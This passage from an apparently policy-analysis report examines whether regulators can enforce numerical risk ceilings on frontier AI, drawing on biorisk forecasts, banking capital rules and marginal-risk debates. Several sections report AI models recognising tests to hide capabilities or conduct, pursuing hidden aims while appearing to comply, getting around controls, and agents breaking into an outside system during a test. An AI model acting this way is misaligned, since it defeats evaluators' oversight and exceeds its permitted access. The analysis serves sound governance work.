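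The same people estimated the chance that humans would cause a major disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, killing at least 100,000 people or costing $1 trillion. The median answer was 0.3%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold difference. After the forecasters learned the trial's results and saw one another's predictions, their answers moved much closer together, and the median fell to 0.2%. This closer agreement doesn't show that the new answers were more accurate, since a year without an outbreak would be consistent with almost any of them.

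The forecasters also judged that if a trial showed AI making novices five times as successful, the chance of an outbreak would roughly double, from 0.3% to 0.7%. Laboratory skill is only one step toward causing an outbreak, so even measuring it precisely leaves most of the uncertainty.

An earlier survey of 46 experts and 22 leading forecasters tied risk to a different test (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*). The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists at solving problems with experiments. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language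 models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

Taken literally, the experts' answers meant the risk was already five times higher. Yet the later group, surveyed after o3 had passed the test, again gave a median of 0.3%. The two surveys had different respondents and slightly different definitions of an outbreak, so the results don't strictly conflict. But a regulator enforcing a 1% limit would have blocked o3's release based on the first survey and allowed it based on the second.

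The experts were more optimistic about safeguards. They put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. Their estimate fell to 0.4% with protections against jailbreaks and a law requiring DNA suppliers to screen orders, so they expected these measures to remove about nine-tenths of the added risk.

### Why AI is harder to analyse than an aircraft

Unlike an aircraft, Wisakanto and colleagues explain, a neural network has no separate parts with known failure rates to combine. They liken the task to modelling a control system "whose logic could spontaneously rewrite itself during operation". Several other difficulties affect misuse and loss of control differently:

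| Difficulty | Misuse by people | Loss of control over a model |
|---|---|---|
| Adversaries adapt | Attackers switch to whichever route the safeguards cover least | The model itself may search for gaps in its controls |
| Models and uses change | Attack data and benchmark scores soon go out of date | A new model may behave differently from the one that evaluators studied |
| Few relevant incidents | Cybercrime is common, but large biological attacks are extremely rare | No catastrophe has happened, and records of near misses are poor |
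| Untested scenarios | Known crimes suggest many of the steps, but some attacks would be new | Analysts have no agreed set of steps |
| Models recognise tests | A model may hide what it can do | A model may hide both what it can do and what it would do |

Attackers can quickly make a risk estimate wrong by adapting. In the imagined release, the safeguards stop 95% of attempts. Suppose half of the attackers they stop then find an unprotected route to the same help, and succeed as often as they would have without safeguards. The residual risk is then about 1 in 1,900 instead of 1 in 20,000, so the company's estimate would be about ten times too low even if it had measured its safeguards perfectly.

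Analysts have no record of AI catastrophes to check their estimates against, whereas an insurer can compare a flood model with flood records. SaferAI's methodology paper notes that the absence of recent biological attacks sets an upper limit on the risk of one. But by the 3/*n* rule that aviation engineers use, fifty years without an attack would show with 95% confidence only that the yearly chance was below about 6%, which is 600 times the imagined ceiling.

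Risk estimates tend to be too low because they include only the scenarios that someone chose to model. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe thought many current methods may give only a lower bound on risk. A regulator enforcing a ceiling needs assurance that the risk is no higher than the limit, which a lower bound can't provide. Methods that multiply the number of attacks attempted without AI by an estimated increase also give zero for a completely new kind of attack, because nobody has attempted one yet.

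### Models that recognise tests

Unlike a pump, which works the same way on a test bench as in an aircraft, a model may behave differently when it can tell that evaluators are testing it. It may behave better than it would in ordinary use, or perform worse on a test of dangerous abilities. Participants in the workshop named this among their concerns about test data.

Suppose a model breaks into an outside system in one of every 1,000 real tasks, but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 90% of tests. In 10,000 tests, evaluators would see about one break-in instead of ten. If the model recognised every test, they would see none, and the 3/*n* rule would suggest a rate below 3 in 10,000, when the real rate was 10 in 10,000. Running more tests would make the evaluators more confident in an estimate that was too low.

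For misuse, researchers can partly avoid this problem by giving people a model and measuring what they achieve. The model might recognise such a trial too, but evaluators can also compare the results with what criminals do outside the laboratory. For loss of control, evaluators need to predict the model's own conduct. For example, OpenAI found that Astra never attacked exposed security systems in its tests, but this is reassuring only to the extent that Astra would act the same way elsewhere.

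Test recognition could also distort the risk estimates themselves if AI models simulating experts supply them. Jackson and colleagues warn that this would be circular, because analysts would be relying on AI models to judge the danger of similar models. A more capable model might skew its answers if it recognises that they will affect an assessment.

### Loss of control

Cybersecurity analysts have a shared catalogue of attack steps, which SaferAI used for its nine models. Jackson and colleagues found no equivalent for loss of control. Estimates of this risk, such as the AI Futures Project's illustrative 75% chance of a takeover, are overall judgements that nobody has derived from steps others can test one at a time.

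Researchers can't safely observe a real loss of control, so *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) scores models on their behaviour and examines whether the score predicts failures in contained simulations. These failures include models pursuing hidden aims while appearing to comply, and groups of models getting around limits that none could easily overcome alone. A score that predicted such failures would help evaluators decide which of two models was more worrying. To turn the score into a yearly probability, evaluators would also need to know how often similar situations arise in real use and whether models act the same way in them.

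*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) studies the people and procedures around a model instead of assigning probabilities to steps. One method maps who controls what to find ways unsafe actions could arise. The other examines how ordinary variation in daily work could gradually create a hazard, even if no single control fails. A developer could use the findings to strengthen its oversight, but they don't include a figure to compare with a ceiling.

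### Do decisions already imply an estimate?

Supporters of numerical estimates can reply that a company accepts some risk whenever it releases a model, whether or not it writes down a number. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, a 2024 paper by Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung with the same title as the later summit account, makes this argument. For example, a company might in effect be accepting a 0.01% increase in the chance that someone acquires a biological weapon. A regulator who requires a particular filter is also at least implicitly judging it good enough. Writing the estimate down lets others find the step they disagree with.

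This is a good reason to make estimates, but a weaker reason to enforce a limit with them. A decision to release a model shows only that the company thought the risk was worth taking. Two companies could make the same decision even if one's risk estimate was a hundred times the other's. To enforce a ceiling, a regulator needs an estimate it can defend when a company challenges the decision to block its model. Koessler and her co-authors considered risk estimates too unreliable for that, and recommended that risk thresholds inform decisions without determining them.

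Insurers sell cover against kinds of terrorist attack that have never happened, but this doesn't necessarily mean they can estimate how likely those attacks are. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) quotes a 2024 request under the US terrorism insurance programme that asked insurers to estimate their losses if a car bomb spread radioactive material over part of Atlanta. The quoted request specified the location, the size of the bomb and the wind. It didn't ask insurers to estimate the likelihood of the attack, and likelihood is the harder part of an AI risk estimate.

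*We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter et al., 2026) argues that the US government should extend its terrorism exercise to the most severe AI risks. One group would keep writing detailed accounts of possible AI catastrophes, and a separate group of insurance specialists would estimate the probability and cost of each. This could uncover harms that nobody had considered, and it might also calm fears about scenarios that prove implausible when examined in detail.

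Insurers can also tolerate errors that would undermine a ceiling. An insurer that knows little about a risk can charge extra, limit what it pays out or decline to sell a policy. If it puts the chance of an attack ten times too high, its customers pay too much, whereas a regulator who made the same error could ban a model that was well below the ceiling.

### What a regulator could enforce now

A regulator could already enforce a numerical ceiling on frequent harms that appear in a developer's records, such as AI agents deleting customers' data or entering systems without permission. Suppose a company's agents carry out a billion tasks a year, and the law allows 1,000 such incidents. Inspectors could use automated tools to check a random sample of 10 million tasks. If they found four incidents or fewer, they could be 95% confident that the company was within the limit. This method works only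 if the records are complete and the tools recognise incidents. It also can't be used for harms too rare to count, including the catastrophes that most proposals for risk ceilings aim to prevent.

For familiar kinds of AI-assisted cybercrime, regulators can at best distinguish risks that differ by orders of magnitude. The cost of cybercrime without AI is uncertain by a factor of ten, and human and simulated experts can differ by another factor of ten about how much AI adds. If the ceiling were $1 billion a year in extra damage, a regulator might reasonably block a model expected to cause $100 billion, but it couldn't defend blocking one expected to cause $2 billion.

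For biological weapons, the evidence doesn't yet support even that much precision. Forecasters' estimates fall well above and well below a ceiling of 1 in 10,000 a year. Comparisons are more reliable, such as how much risk a filter removes, or how much a public release adds compared with a release to two hundred vetted researchers. Larger and more frequent laboratory trials would improve the estimate for one important step, but not the estimate of how many people would attempt an attack.

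Regulators can't currently distinguish a yearly risk of 1 in 100 from one of 1 in 10,000 for loss of control or entirely new kinds of attack. Analysts have no agreed method for estimating these risks and no past cases to check their estimates against, and a model may behave differently in tests than in use. If a law set a numerical ceiling on these risks today, each ruling would depend mainly on whose judgement the regulator trusted.

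## Would companies' estimates stay honest under a ceiling?

A risk ceiling gives a company a reason to keep its risk estimate low. In the imagined release, the best guess of the yearly risk rises to 1 in 2,000 once the model has ten times as many users, above the limit of 1 in 10,000. The company could improve its filters or turn users away. It could also lower each of the five inputs to its estimate by 30%, which would reduce the estimate to about 1 in 12,000. Each input was uncertain by a factor of three, so an inspector would struggle to show that any of the new values was wrong.

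A company can lower its risk estimate without lying, because it holds the test data, picks the scenarios and decides when to stop looking for more. If its managers ask analysts to recheck the high numbers but not the low ones, the total will drift down. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler et al., 2024) warns that companies can exploit the subjectivity of risk estimation to get the results they want, "with an added veneer of plausibility".

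Safeguard requirements have a different weakness, which is that a company gains from passing the inspection even if the safeguard doesn't work. For example, a company could train its filter on the attacks inspectors usually try, so that it blocks nearly all of them but lets new ones through. An inspector can expose this by testing the filter with new attacks, but a regulator has no similar way to show that a company has underestimated the risk of a catastrophe that hasn't happened.

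### How banks came to estimate their own risk

Banking provides the best evidence on this problem, because regulators let banks estimate the risks that determined their own capital requirements, and enough borrowers default for researchers to check the estimates. Capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses before depositors or taxpayers have to. The Basel Committee, a group of banking regulators, sets international minimum standards for it.

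The committee's 1988 agreement sorted assets into groups with fixed risk weights from 0 to 100%, and banks needed capital equal to 8% of the weighted total. A €100 million company loan with a weight of 100% required €8 million of capital. Because every asset in a group had the same weight, a bank could earn more by choosing the riskiest assets in the group.

The next agreement, Basel II, took effect in 2007 and let banks replace the fixed weights with their own models. A bank estimates the probability that a borrower will default within a year, and a formula converts this into a capital requirement. At a probability of 0.38%, the €100 million loan needs about €5.2 million of capital. Supervisors had to approve each model. Banks needed at least three years of experience using it internally and had to check it against actual defaults every year.

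In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) tested how this worked at the 45 German banks that adopted the models. Supervisors approved the models gradually, so for several years a bank's estimates determined the capital it needed for some loans but not for others. A firm that defaults on one loan usually defaults on all of them, so banks should reach similar estimates of its default risk. But for the same firm in the same year, the estimates were 22 to 29% lower where they determined capital.

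The averages for 2008 to 2012 show the same pattern:

| | Loans whose capital depended on the estimate | Loans whose capital didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated yearly default rate | 1.76% | 2.62% |
| Actual yearly default rate | 2.59% | 2.17% |
| Interest rate, for a smaller sample | 8.8% | 7.9% |

The banks greatly underestimated risk when their estimates affected how much capital they had to hold, but somewhat overestimated it otherwise. They also charged more interest on the loans they reported as safer, which suggests they knew the real risk.

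Estimates were furthest off where a low figure saved the most capital. For the quarter of loans that looked safest under the models, banks predicted an average default rate of 0.06%, but the actual rate was 0.53%. Banks with little capital to spare also gave lower estimates for the same firm than better-capitalised banks did. If regulators had used actual default rates, the capital required for the unsecured part of these loans would have been €34.7 billion higher, an increase of 76%.

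Behn and colleagues, who do not accuse the banks of fraud, found that risk estimates for existing loans barely changed when the loans moved to the new system. Most of the error came from loans made after the reform, perhaps because banks stopped recording unfavourable impressions of borrowers. Selection may also have contributed. A bank whose model is too optimistic about a firm offers the best terms and wins the loan, so the risk estimates on its books are too low even if nobody intended it. AI developers would face the same problem if whichever company had the lowest risk estimate released its model first.

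The banks that adopted the models expanded their lending by about 9% relative to other banks. This resembles offsetting, except that part of the safety gain existed only in the estimates. An AI company that understated its risk per query could likewise serve more users under the same ceiling.

Supervisors missed the problem partly because they checked hundreds of models one at a time. A portfolio of 100 loans from the safest quarter would have a 59% chance of no defaults in a year, even at the true default rate of 0.53%. Supervisors also didn't see the interest rates on individual loans.

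### Two repairs and their retreat

In 2017, the Basel Committee agreed on an output floor, which requires a bank using its own models to hold at least 72.5% of the capital it would need under the standard weights. If the standard weights produce a figure of €8 billion and the bank's models produce a figure of €4 billion, the bank needs €5.8 billion. It gains nothing by lowering its estimates past the point where the floor applies, but it still gains by reducing its requirement from €8 billion to €5.8 billion.

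The other fix is a leverage limit, which requires a bank to hold capital equal to at least a fixed percentage of its total assets, regardless of how risky it estimates them to be. But the limit requires as much capital for a government bond as for a risky loan of the same size, so a bank that has reached it can earn more by switching to riskier assets. Regulators therefore combine it with risk-based requirements. A later review, *Model-Based Capital Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2025), favoured simpler rules such as leverage limits, backed by strong capital requirements.

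By 2026, the United States was moving away from both repairs. In March, regulators proposed new capital rules without an output floor. In April, the leverage requirement for the eight largest American banks fell from 5% to an average of about 3.9%, according to *Courting Crisis* (Kress, 2026), which argues against the changes.

The proposal would also stop banks from using their own models for credit risk, according to a summary of the Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Capital Rule* (2026). This would remove the discretion that the German banks had used. Simpson Thacher's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026) explains that banks could still use their own models for market risk, the risk of losses from changing prices, if supervisors approved the models for each trading desk. Kress objects that the standard calculation for market risk would become a cap instead of a floor, so a bank whose own model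 produced a higher requirement could use the lower standard figure. Regulators do not appear to have issued a final rule by early December 2026.

Wilkes (2026) reported in May, in *Europe's next chore*, that the American decision had left the EU with difficult choices about its own floor. By November, according to Walker (2026) in *Rewriting the output floor*, the options included making temporary relief from the floor permanent, which would cut requirements more than any other option by 2033.

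For AI, the closest equivalent of the floor would be a set of safeguards that a company must install whatever its estimate, and that of the leverage limit would be a cap on something countable, such as computation. Either would limit what a company could gain from a low estimate. But the banking measures lost support within a decade, even though a financial crisis had prompted them, so AI regulators shouldn't assume that similar measures would last.

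### Taking the estimate out of the company's hands

A regulator could require an outside body to estimate the risk, but this works only if the company can't choose among several estimates. Suppose five bodies make honest, independent estimates, each as uncertain as the imagined company's own. If the company may choose which one to submit, it can pick the lowest, which will typically be between five and six times too low. The regulator should therefore appoint the assessors and see every estimate they produce.

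*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* suggests having different assessors estimate different steps of a risk scenario. For a biological attack, one might estimate how much a model helps with acquiring a pathogen and another how much it helps with releasing it. An assessor who sees only one step can't easily aim for a total below the limit. The method doesn't help with scenarios that the company left out, so someone independent also has to choose the steps.

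An outside assessor of AI may be less biased than the developer but know less about the model. *Supranational Supervision* (Haselmann, Singla and Vig, 2022) found a similar tradeoff when bank supervision moved from national authorities to a central European one. The central supervisor required more capital for loans to the same firm and ended the favourable treatment that local supervisors had given larger banks, but the banks' risk models also became less informative.

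The regulator could also make the estimate itself. The US Federal Reserve does this in its yearly stress test, which estimates how much large banks would lose in an imagined recession and helps set their capital requirements. In September 2026, the Federal Reserve (2026) finalised changes meant to make the test more transparent and its results less volatile. It will invite public comment on its scenarios and models every year and average the results over two years (Campbell, 2026).

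Openness lets outsiders find mistakes, but it also helps banks arrange their business to suit the test. For a similar reason, Behn and colleagues doubted that models run by supervisors would solve the German problem, although they expected less bias. Averaging would be a poor choice for AI because if a model's risk rose from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 7,000 within a year, the two-year average would still be slightly below a ceiling of 1 in 10,000.

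Evaluators who work inside the company could be independent and still have access to information. They could read earlier drafts of an estimate, ask why analysts dropped a scenario, and look at the evidence the company uses for its own decisions. In the German study, that evidence was the interest rate. For an AI developer, that evidence might be how tightly the company restricts a model among its own staff, or how much money it sets aside for incidents. METR needed this kind of access to check Anthropic's figure for AI-driven acceleration.

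Embedded evaluators may come to share their hosts' views, and the favours that local supervisors did for large banks are a warning of this. Rotating evaluators regularly would help, as would having the regulator pay them and decide their careers. The regulator would also need enough evaluators. When the European Central Bank began reviewing banks' models in 2017, it used around 100 staff for more than 200 on-site examinations, and those models were much better understood than frontier AI.

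### Deciding on the upper end of the range

A regulator could compare the ceiling with the upper end of a company's range instead of its best guess. Suppose a company puts the yearly risk from a new model at 1 in 60,000, using five independent steps that are each uncertain by a factor of three. The upper end, which the true risk has a 5% chance of exceeding, is about 1 in 5,100. The company then pays for trials that narrow three of the steps to within a factor of 1.5, and its best guess stays the same. With a ceiling of 1 in 10,000, the results are:

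| Model | Best guess | Upper end | Rule based on best guess | Rule based on upper end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New model before trials | 1 in 60,000 | 1 in 5,100 | Passes | Fails |
| New model after trials | 1 in 60,000 | 1 in 10,900 | Passes | Passes |
| Safer model without trials | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 8,600 | Passes | Fails |

The trials could only hurt the company under a rule based on the best guess, because it already passes that rule and bad results might raise its estimate. But the company needs the trials to release its model if the rule is based on the upper end.

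If the best estimate of the safer model's risk is exactly right, the regulator has blocked a model with a tenth of the permitted risk, and perhaps delayed research that would have saved lives. A less demanding rule might accept a 20% chance that the true risk exceeds the upper end of the range. Both models would then pass without trials, but so would more dangerous ones. The stricter rule also becomes a ban if no affordable trial can narrow the range, and there may be no such trial for estimating how many people would attempt a biological attack.

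Under an upper-end rule, a company would still be tempted to understate risk, because it can claim to be more certain than it is. If it declared its estimate for every step accurate to within a factor of 1.5, the new model's upper end would fall to 1 in 24,000 without a single trial. The regulator could prevent this by assigning a wide default range to each step and letting the company narrow it only with evidence that others have checked.

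Bank regulators have used a similar principle. The Basel rules require a bank to hold more capital against a market risk if it lacks reliable price data to model that risk. The American proposal would instead lower the requirement in such cases, and Kress argues that this would encourage banks to move into areas where data are scarce.

### Penalties when incidents contradict an estimate

Penalties can discourage low estimates only if something eventually exposes them. A regulator can check an estimate without waiting for a catastrophe by counting the more frequent events it predicts. After the imagined model's users increase tenfold, the company's figures imply 100 serious attempts a year to misuse it, five of which get past the safeguards. If inspectors find that 12 got past, the company's figures are probably wrong, because they give only about a 1 in 200 chance of 12 or more. This tests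 two of the five steps, but it can't show whether the company understated the chance that an attack would kill a thousand people.

The expected penalty also has to exceed the gain. If a low estimate earns a company an extra $500 million and the regulator has a 10% chance of catching it, the fine would have to exceed $5 billion to remove the expected profit. The EU's maximum fine, 3% of yearly revenue, would be that large only for a company with more than $167 billion in revenue. California's maximum of $1 million would barely reduce the expected profit.

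Fining companies for surprising incidents gives them a reason not to look for any. A regulator could reduce this problem by fining concealment more heavily than error and by being lenient with companies that report surprises themselves and promptly raise their estimates.

### Fixing the criteria in advance

A company that sets its limit after seeing the estimate can find a reason to accept the result. Setting the limit first, as the EU code requires, prevents this. But *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* points out that a limit set in advance increases the temptation to lower the estimate. The company would therefore also have to commit to its method before it knows how the model performs, by recording which scenarios it will include, which tests it will run and how it will turn their results into probabilities.

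A fixed method for estimating risk can become outdated when someone discovers a new kind of attack. The regulator could let a company immediately make changes that raise its estimate, but require outside approval for any change that lowers it.

Companies might blame bad estimates on rigid methods, but the German results give little reason to expect that more freedom would have made the banks' estimates more accurate. Behn and colleagues considered rigidity as an explanation because banks had to keep using the models that supervisors had approved. They compared a basic version of the system, in which banks estimated only the probability of default, with an advanced version in which banks also estimated how much they would lose. Under the advanced version, where banks had more freedom, risk weights tended to be lower and actual losses higher, though the sample was too small for a firm statistical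 conclusion.

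## What should a ceiling cover, and how high should it be?

A risk ceiling needs a unit as well as a number. Suppose that 15 models each have a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a year, and that these chances are independent. The chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − 0.999¹⁵ ≈ 1.5% a year,

and over ten years it is 1 − 0.999¹⁵⁰, or about 14%. Every developer could obey a ceiling of 0.1% per model while the public faced a one-in-seven chance of a catastrophe within a decade.

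The chances probably aren't independent, because developers use similar technology. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a training method they all share has a dangerous flaw. If it does, each model has a 1% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe. Otherwise, none of them has any chance of causing one. Each model's risk is still 0.1% in the first year, and the combined risk is still about 1.4%. Over ten years, however, the combined risk is about 8% instead of 14%. The correlation lowers the long-run total, but discovering the flaw could put every model over its limit at once.

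Adding up separate estimates can also make the total too low, because studying each model alone misses the dangers that arise from models in combination. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, point out that an attacker might combine two models with different strengths, and that models that escaped their developers' control might exchange code.

### Ceilings for a model, a company or an industry

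Suppose the 15 models belong to five companies with three models each. A regulator could limit the yearly risk from each model to 0.1%, from each company to 0.3%, or from the whole industry to 1.5%. All three rules permit the same total today, but they respond differently to growth:

| Ceiling | Total permitted today | If every company doubles its number of models | If five similar companies enter |
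|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% per model | 1.5% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 0.3% per company | 1.5% | 1.5% | 3.0% |
| 1.5% for the industry | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% |

A ceiling per model also gives companies a reason to split up their products. A company could train separate models for biology, hacking and persuasion, and claim three allowances instead of one. A ceiling per company removes that reason, but someone must then add up different kinds of risk. Ziosi and colleagues found that companies' frameworks mostly judge each risk separately and often leave the total implicit. If a company's models have a 1 in 20,000 chance each year of causing mass deaths through biology, and the same chance through cyberattacks and through loss of control, each risk is below a limit of 1 in 10,000, but the total is about 1 in 6,700. Harms with no common unit, such as deaths and the loss of public trust, are harder to add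 up.

How high a ceiling should be depends on which harms it covers and over what period. According to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* by Koessler et al., American regulators once limited the risk from each of three rocket-launch hazards (debris, toxic gas and blast) to 30 in a million. When they replaced these with one limit for all three hazards, they set it at 1 in 10,000, roughly the sum of the old limits. A limit on harm within 12 months fits a company's yearly planning, but it could miss harm from someone who gets a model's help this year and may need several years to build a weapon.

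An industry-wide ceiling has to be divided among companies. Suppose the limit is 0.5% a year and there are five companies. Equal shares would give each company 0.1%, and a sixth company could enter only if the others cut their risk by a sixth or the regulator had kept some of the allowance in reserve. Shares based on each company's current risk would disrupt existing business least but reward the companies that already take the most risk. An auction would raise money for the public and favour the companies that could earn the most from each unit of risk. Like trading in unused risk, it would also favour companies with optimistic risk estimates.

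If a ceiling covers the whole industry, a national regulator can allocate to domestic companies only the risk that remains after counting foreign developers. Under a yearly ceiling of about 0.5%, domestic companies can share about 0.2% if foreign developers pose a risk of 0.3%. If foreign developers pose 0.6%, the total would exceed the ceiling even if the regulator closed every domestic company. An industry total therefore requires either an international agreement or a limit that applies only to the domestic share.

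### Models that never leave the company

A ceiling that covers only released models would miss risks that arise before release. Developers often use their most advanced systems internally first, and Ziosi and colleagues cite research suggesting that there may be few rules for deciding when to do so. Outsiders might steal an unreleased model's weights even though they can't query it. The model might also get around its controls, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face during a test. A company can also run thousands of copies of an unreleased model to do its research, which increases the scale of use without adding customers.

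A ceiling per company could cover training, testing and internal use as well as products. A company that moved a dangerous model from public use into its own laboratories would then still have to count the risk. If the limit were 0.1% a year and the company's products accounted for 0.06%, its internal work could add no more than about 0.04%. The regulator would need records of how many copies of its models the company ran, what they could access and who supervised them.

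### Small additions to a large risk

A developer can truthfully claim to add little risk even when the industry adds a great deal. Suppose five companies release equally capable models without safeguards, and an attacker needs only one of them. The yearly chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 100,000 with no such model available and 1 in 1,000 with one or more. Any one company could withdraw its model without changing the risk, so each model's marginal risk is zero. But together the five models make a catastrophe 100 times more likely, and a rule that limited only marginal risk would let all five stay on the market.

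The same example supports marginal risk as a guide for a single company. A company that withdrew alone would lose its customers and protect nobody. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, says the heads of the main AI companies want to disarm but can't do so unilaterally, because competitors would overtake them and investors would remove them (Fortune, 2026). Marginal risk is also usually easier to measure, since comparing two models doesn't require estimating the absolute probability of a rare catastrophe.

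Marginal risk can also help regulators decide which models to examine most closely. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) proposes the most intensive testing and outside audits for downloadable models that exceed the best closed ones, and lighter measures for those well below them.

But it is often hard to establish that a model adds little risk. Williams and colleagues explain that another weakly protected model leaves the risk of misuse unchanged only if attackers already know which existing model would help them, can easily switch to it and would gain nothing from using both. A company also has to judge its rival's abilities and safeguards from outside, and the rival may keep some of those safeguards secret. The argument that a model adds little risk is weaker still for accidents such as bad medical advice, because the harm grows with the number of people exposed.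 If two models each have a 1% chance of escaping human control, the risk of an escape could be nearly double that from one model alone.

*marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects on moral grounds to judging developers by their marginal risk. It argues that if a laboratory's poor security creates a 1% chance of a pandemic each month, the existence of an equally careless laboratory doesn't make its conduct acceptable. It also argues that, with three to ten frontier developers, each one's marginal risk should be only three to ten times smaller than the total, which is too small a reduction to make a risk of extinction acceptable.

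A commenter showed that marginal risk can be much smaller than that. Suppose each of three developers has an 80% chance of building an AI system that could kill everyone, and the first such system has only a 10% chance of being safe. The chance of disaster is 72% with one developer, 86.4% with two and 89.3% with three. The third developer adds less than three percentage points to a risk that almost nobody would accept. The post's author agreed that the original calculation was too simple. The correction strengthens the case against limiting marginal risk alone, because the higher the total risk is, the less another developer can add.

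Which measure to use depends on what the decision-maker can change. A company can't withdraw its rivals' models, so marginal risk shows what its own withdrawal would achieve. A regulator with authority over all five companies can restrict them together, so it should count the whole increase from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000. If one of the models is foreign, or people have already downloaded its weights, the regulator can't remove its contribution to the risk and should treat it as part of the baseline. The regulator should still report the absolute risk, since that shows how much an international agreement could achieve.

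To be consistent, a company that counts only its model's marginal risk should weigh that risk against the model's marginal benefits, not its total benefits. If rivals' models already provide most of the dangerous help that its model would give, they probably also provide most of the useful help.

### One model, several baselines

A marginal-risk limit can permit or forbid the same model depending on the baseline. Suppose that with a new model available, the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 10 in 100,000, and the rule allows a model to add no more than 5 in 100,000:

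| Baseline | Risk at the baseline | Added by the new model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools available in 2023 | 1 in 100,000 | 9 in 100,000 | Fails |
| The company's previous model | 6 in 100,000 | 4 in 100,000 | Passes |
| Rivals' current models | 9 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | Passes |

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* reviewed developers' policies and found them inconsistent about whether the baseline included modern AI. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with safety frameworks in October 2025 referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. Such clauses could take effect suddenly, because one company that abandoned its safeguards would lower the baseline for all the others.

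Gradual drift is also faster when several companies add to it. If ten companies each raise the total risk by 1% a month, it more than triples in a year. Developers can make each addition look smaller by releasing models more often with less improvement in each. If companies also count the models they expect from rivals, each may behave recklessly on the grounds that the others will.

Percentages can also hide the size of an increase. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* points out that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. A marginal limit should therefore specify the number of extra deaths or the added probability, measured from a fixed date.

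### Risks that people already accept

Regulators have mostly chosen acceptable levels of risk by observing the risks people take, copying other industries, or weighing costs against benefits. The best-known attempt at the first approach was a 1969 study by Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer whom *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) describes as a pioneer of probabilistic risk analysis. Starr compared the death rates of various activities with their economic benefits and concluded that people accept roughly 1,000 times as much risk from voluntary activities, such as skiing, as from involuntary ones with similar benefits. By this rule, if drivers accept a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of death, people exposed to AI development without choosing it should face a yearly chance of no more than 1 in 10 million for a similar benefit.

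The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and his colleagues criticised this method, arguing that people may tolerate a risk only because they don't know about it or can't avoid it. In 1978, they asked 76 members of an American civic organisation about 30 activities and technologies, and most of the existing risks were generally considered too high. The sample was small and unrepresentative, but the objection doesn't depend on the survey. People who keep using AI products haven't necessarily accepted the chance of a catastrophe, especially since they would face the same risk if they stopped.

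Copying other industries is more common, but regulators can easily copy the wrong kind of limit. Britain's nuclear limits of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million a year apply to the chance that a particular member of the public dies. Suppose an AI model has a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of killing a thousand people, and everyone on Earth is equally exposed. Each person's risk is then about 1 in 80 billion, far below the stricter British limit. If the model instead had a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of killing everyone, the average toll would be 800,000 deaths a year, and each person's risk would be 1 in 10,000, the boundary of what British regulators call unacceptable.

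### Stricter limits for larger disasters

Many regulators therefore set separate limits for events that kill many people at once. For a disaster with 1,000 deaths, Koessler and her co-authors report acceptable yearly probabilities between 1 in a million and 1 in 100 billion, depending on country and industry. British authorities treated 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable for transporting dangerous substances. Swiss authorities set the corresponding limit for fixed installations and tunnels at 1 in a billion, 100,000 times stricter. The ceiling in the imagined AI release, 1 in 10,000 for 1,000 deaths, matches the more lenient British limit.

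A regulator can extend such a limit to larger disasters with the formula

*F* = *C*/*N*ᵃ,

where *F* is the highest acceptable yearly probability of an event that kills *N* people, *C* is a constant, and *a* sets how quickly the limit tightens. If *a* is 1, a disaster ten times as deadly must be ten times less likely, so the expected number of deaths stays the same. If *a* is 2, it must be 100 times less likely, because society considers one disaster with 10,000 deaths worse than ten with 1,000 each.

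With the British figure for 1,000 deaths as the starting point and an *a* of 1, the limit for an event that kills all 8 billion people is about 1 in 80 billion a year. A larger *a* lowers the limit further. This calculation counts only people alive today, so people who give weight to future generations would want a stricter limit for extinction.

### How much should benefits count?

Greater benefits can justify accepting more risk. Maritime regulators applied this idea by using aviation as a standard, because it has good data and an excellent safety record. They calculated airlines' revenue per death, with revenue as the measure of benefit, and applied the ratio to shipping. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* questions whether this would work for AI, since a company's revenue may not reflect the value of a scientific discovery.

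Lives saved are a simpler measure. Suppose a new generation of AI would prevent a million deaths a year. If a death prevented counts as much as a death caused, and only living people count, those benefits would balance a yearly extinction risk of about 1 in 8,000. But regulators can often delay a technology without giving it up, and then the relevant comparison is between the lives lost to delay and the risk that the delay removes. If a year's delay would halve the extinction risk for every later year, the delay might be worth a million deaths that year, even if the technology's benefits exceed its risks.

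*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) similarly considers how large a chance of catastrophe a benevolent planner would accept in return for faster economic growth. Any answer depends on how much extra income is worth to people who are already well off, who receives that income, and whether the planner is more worried about blocking a safe model or allowing a dangerous one.

### Numbers proposed for AI

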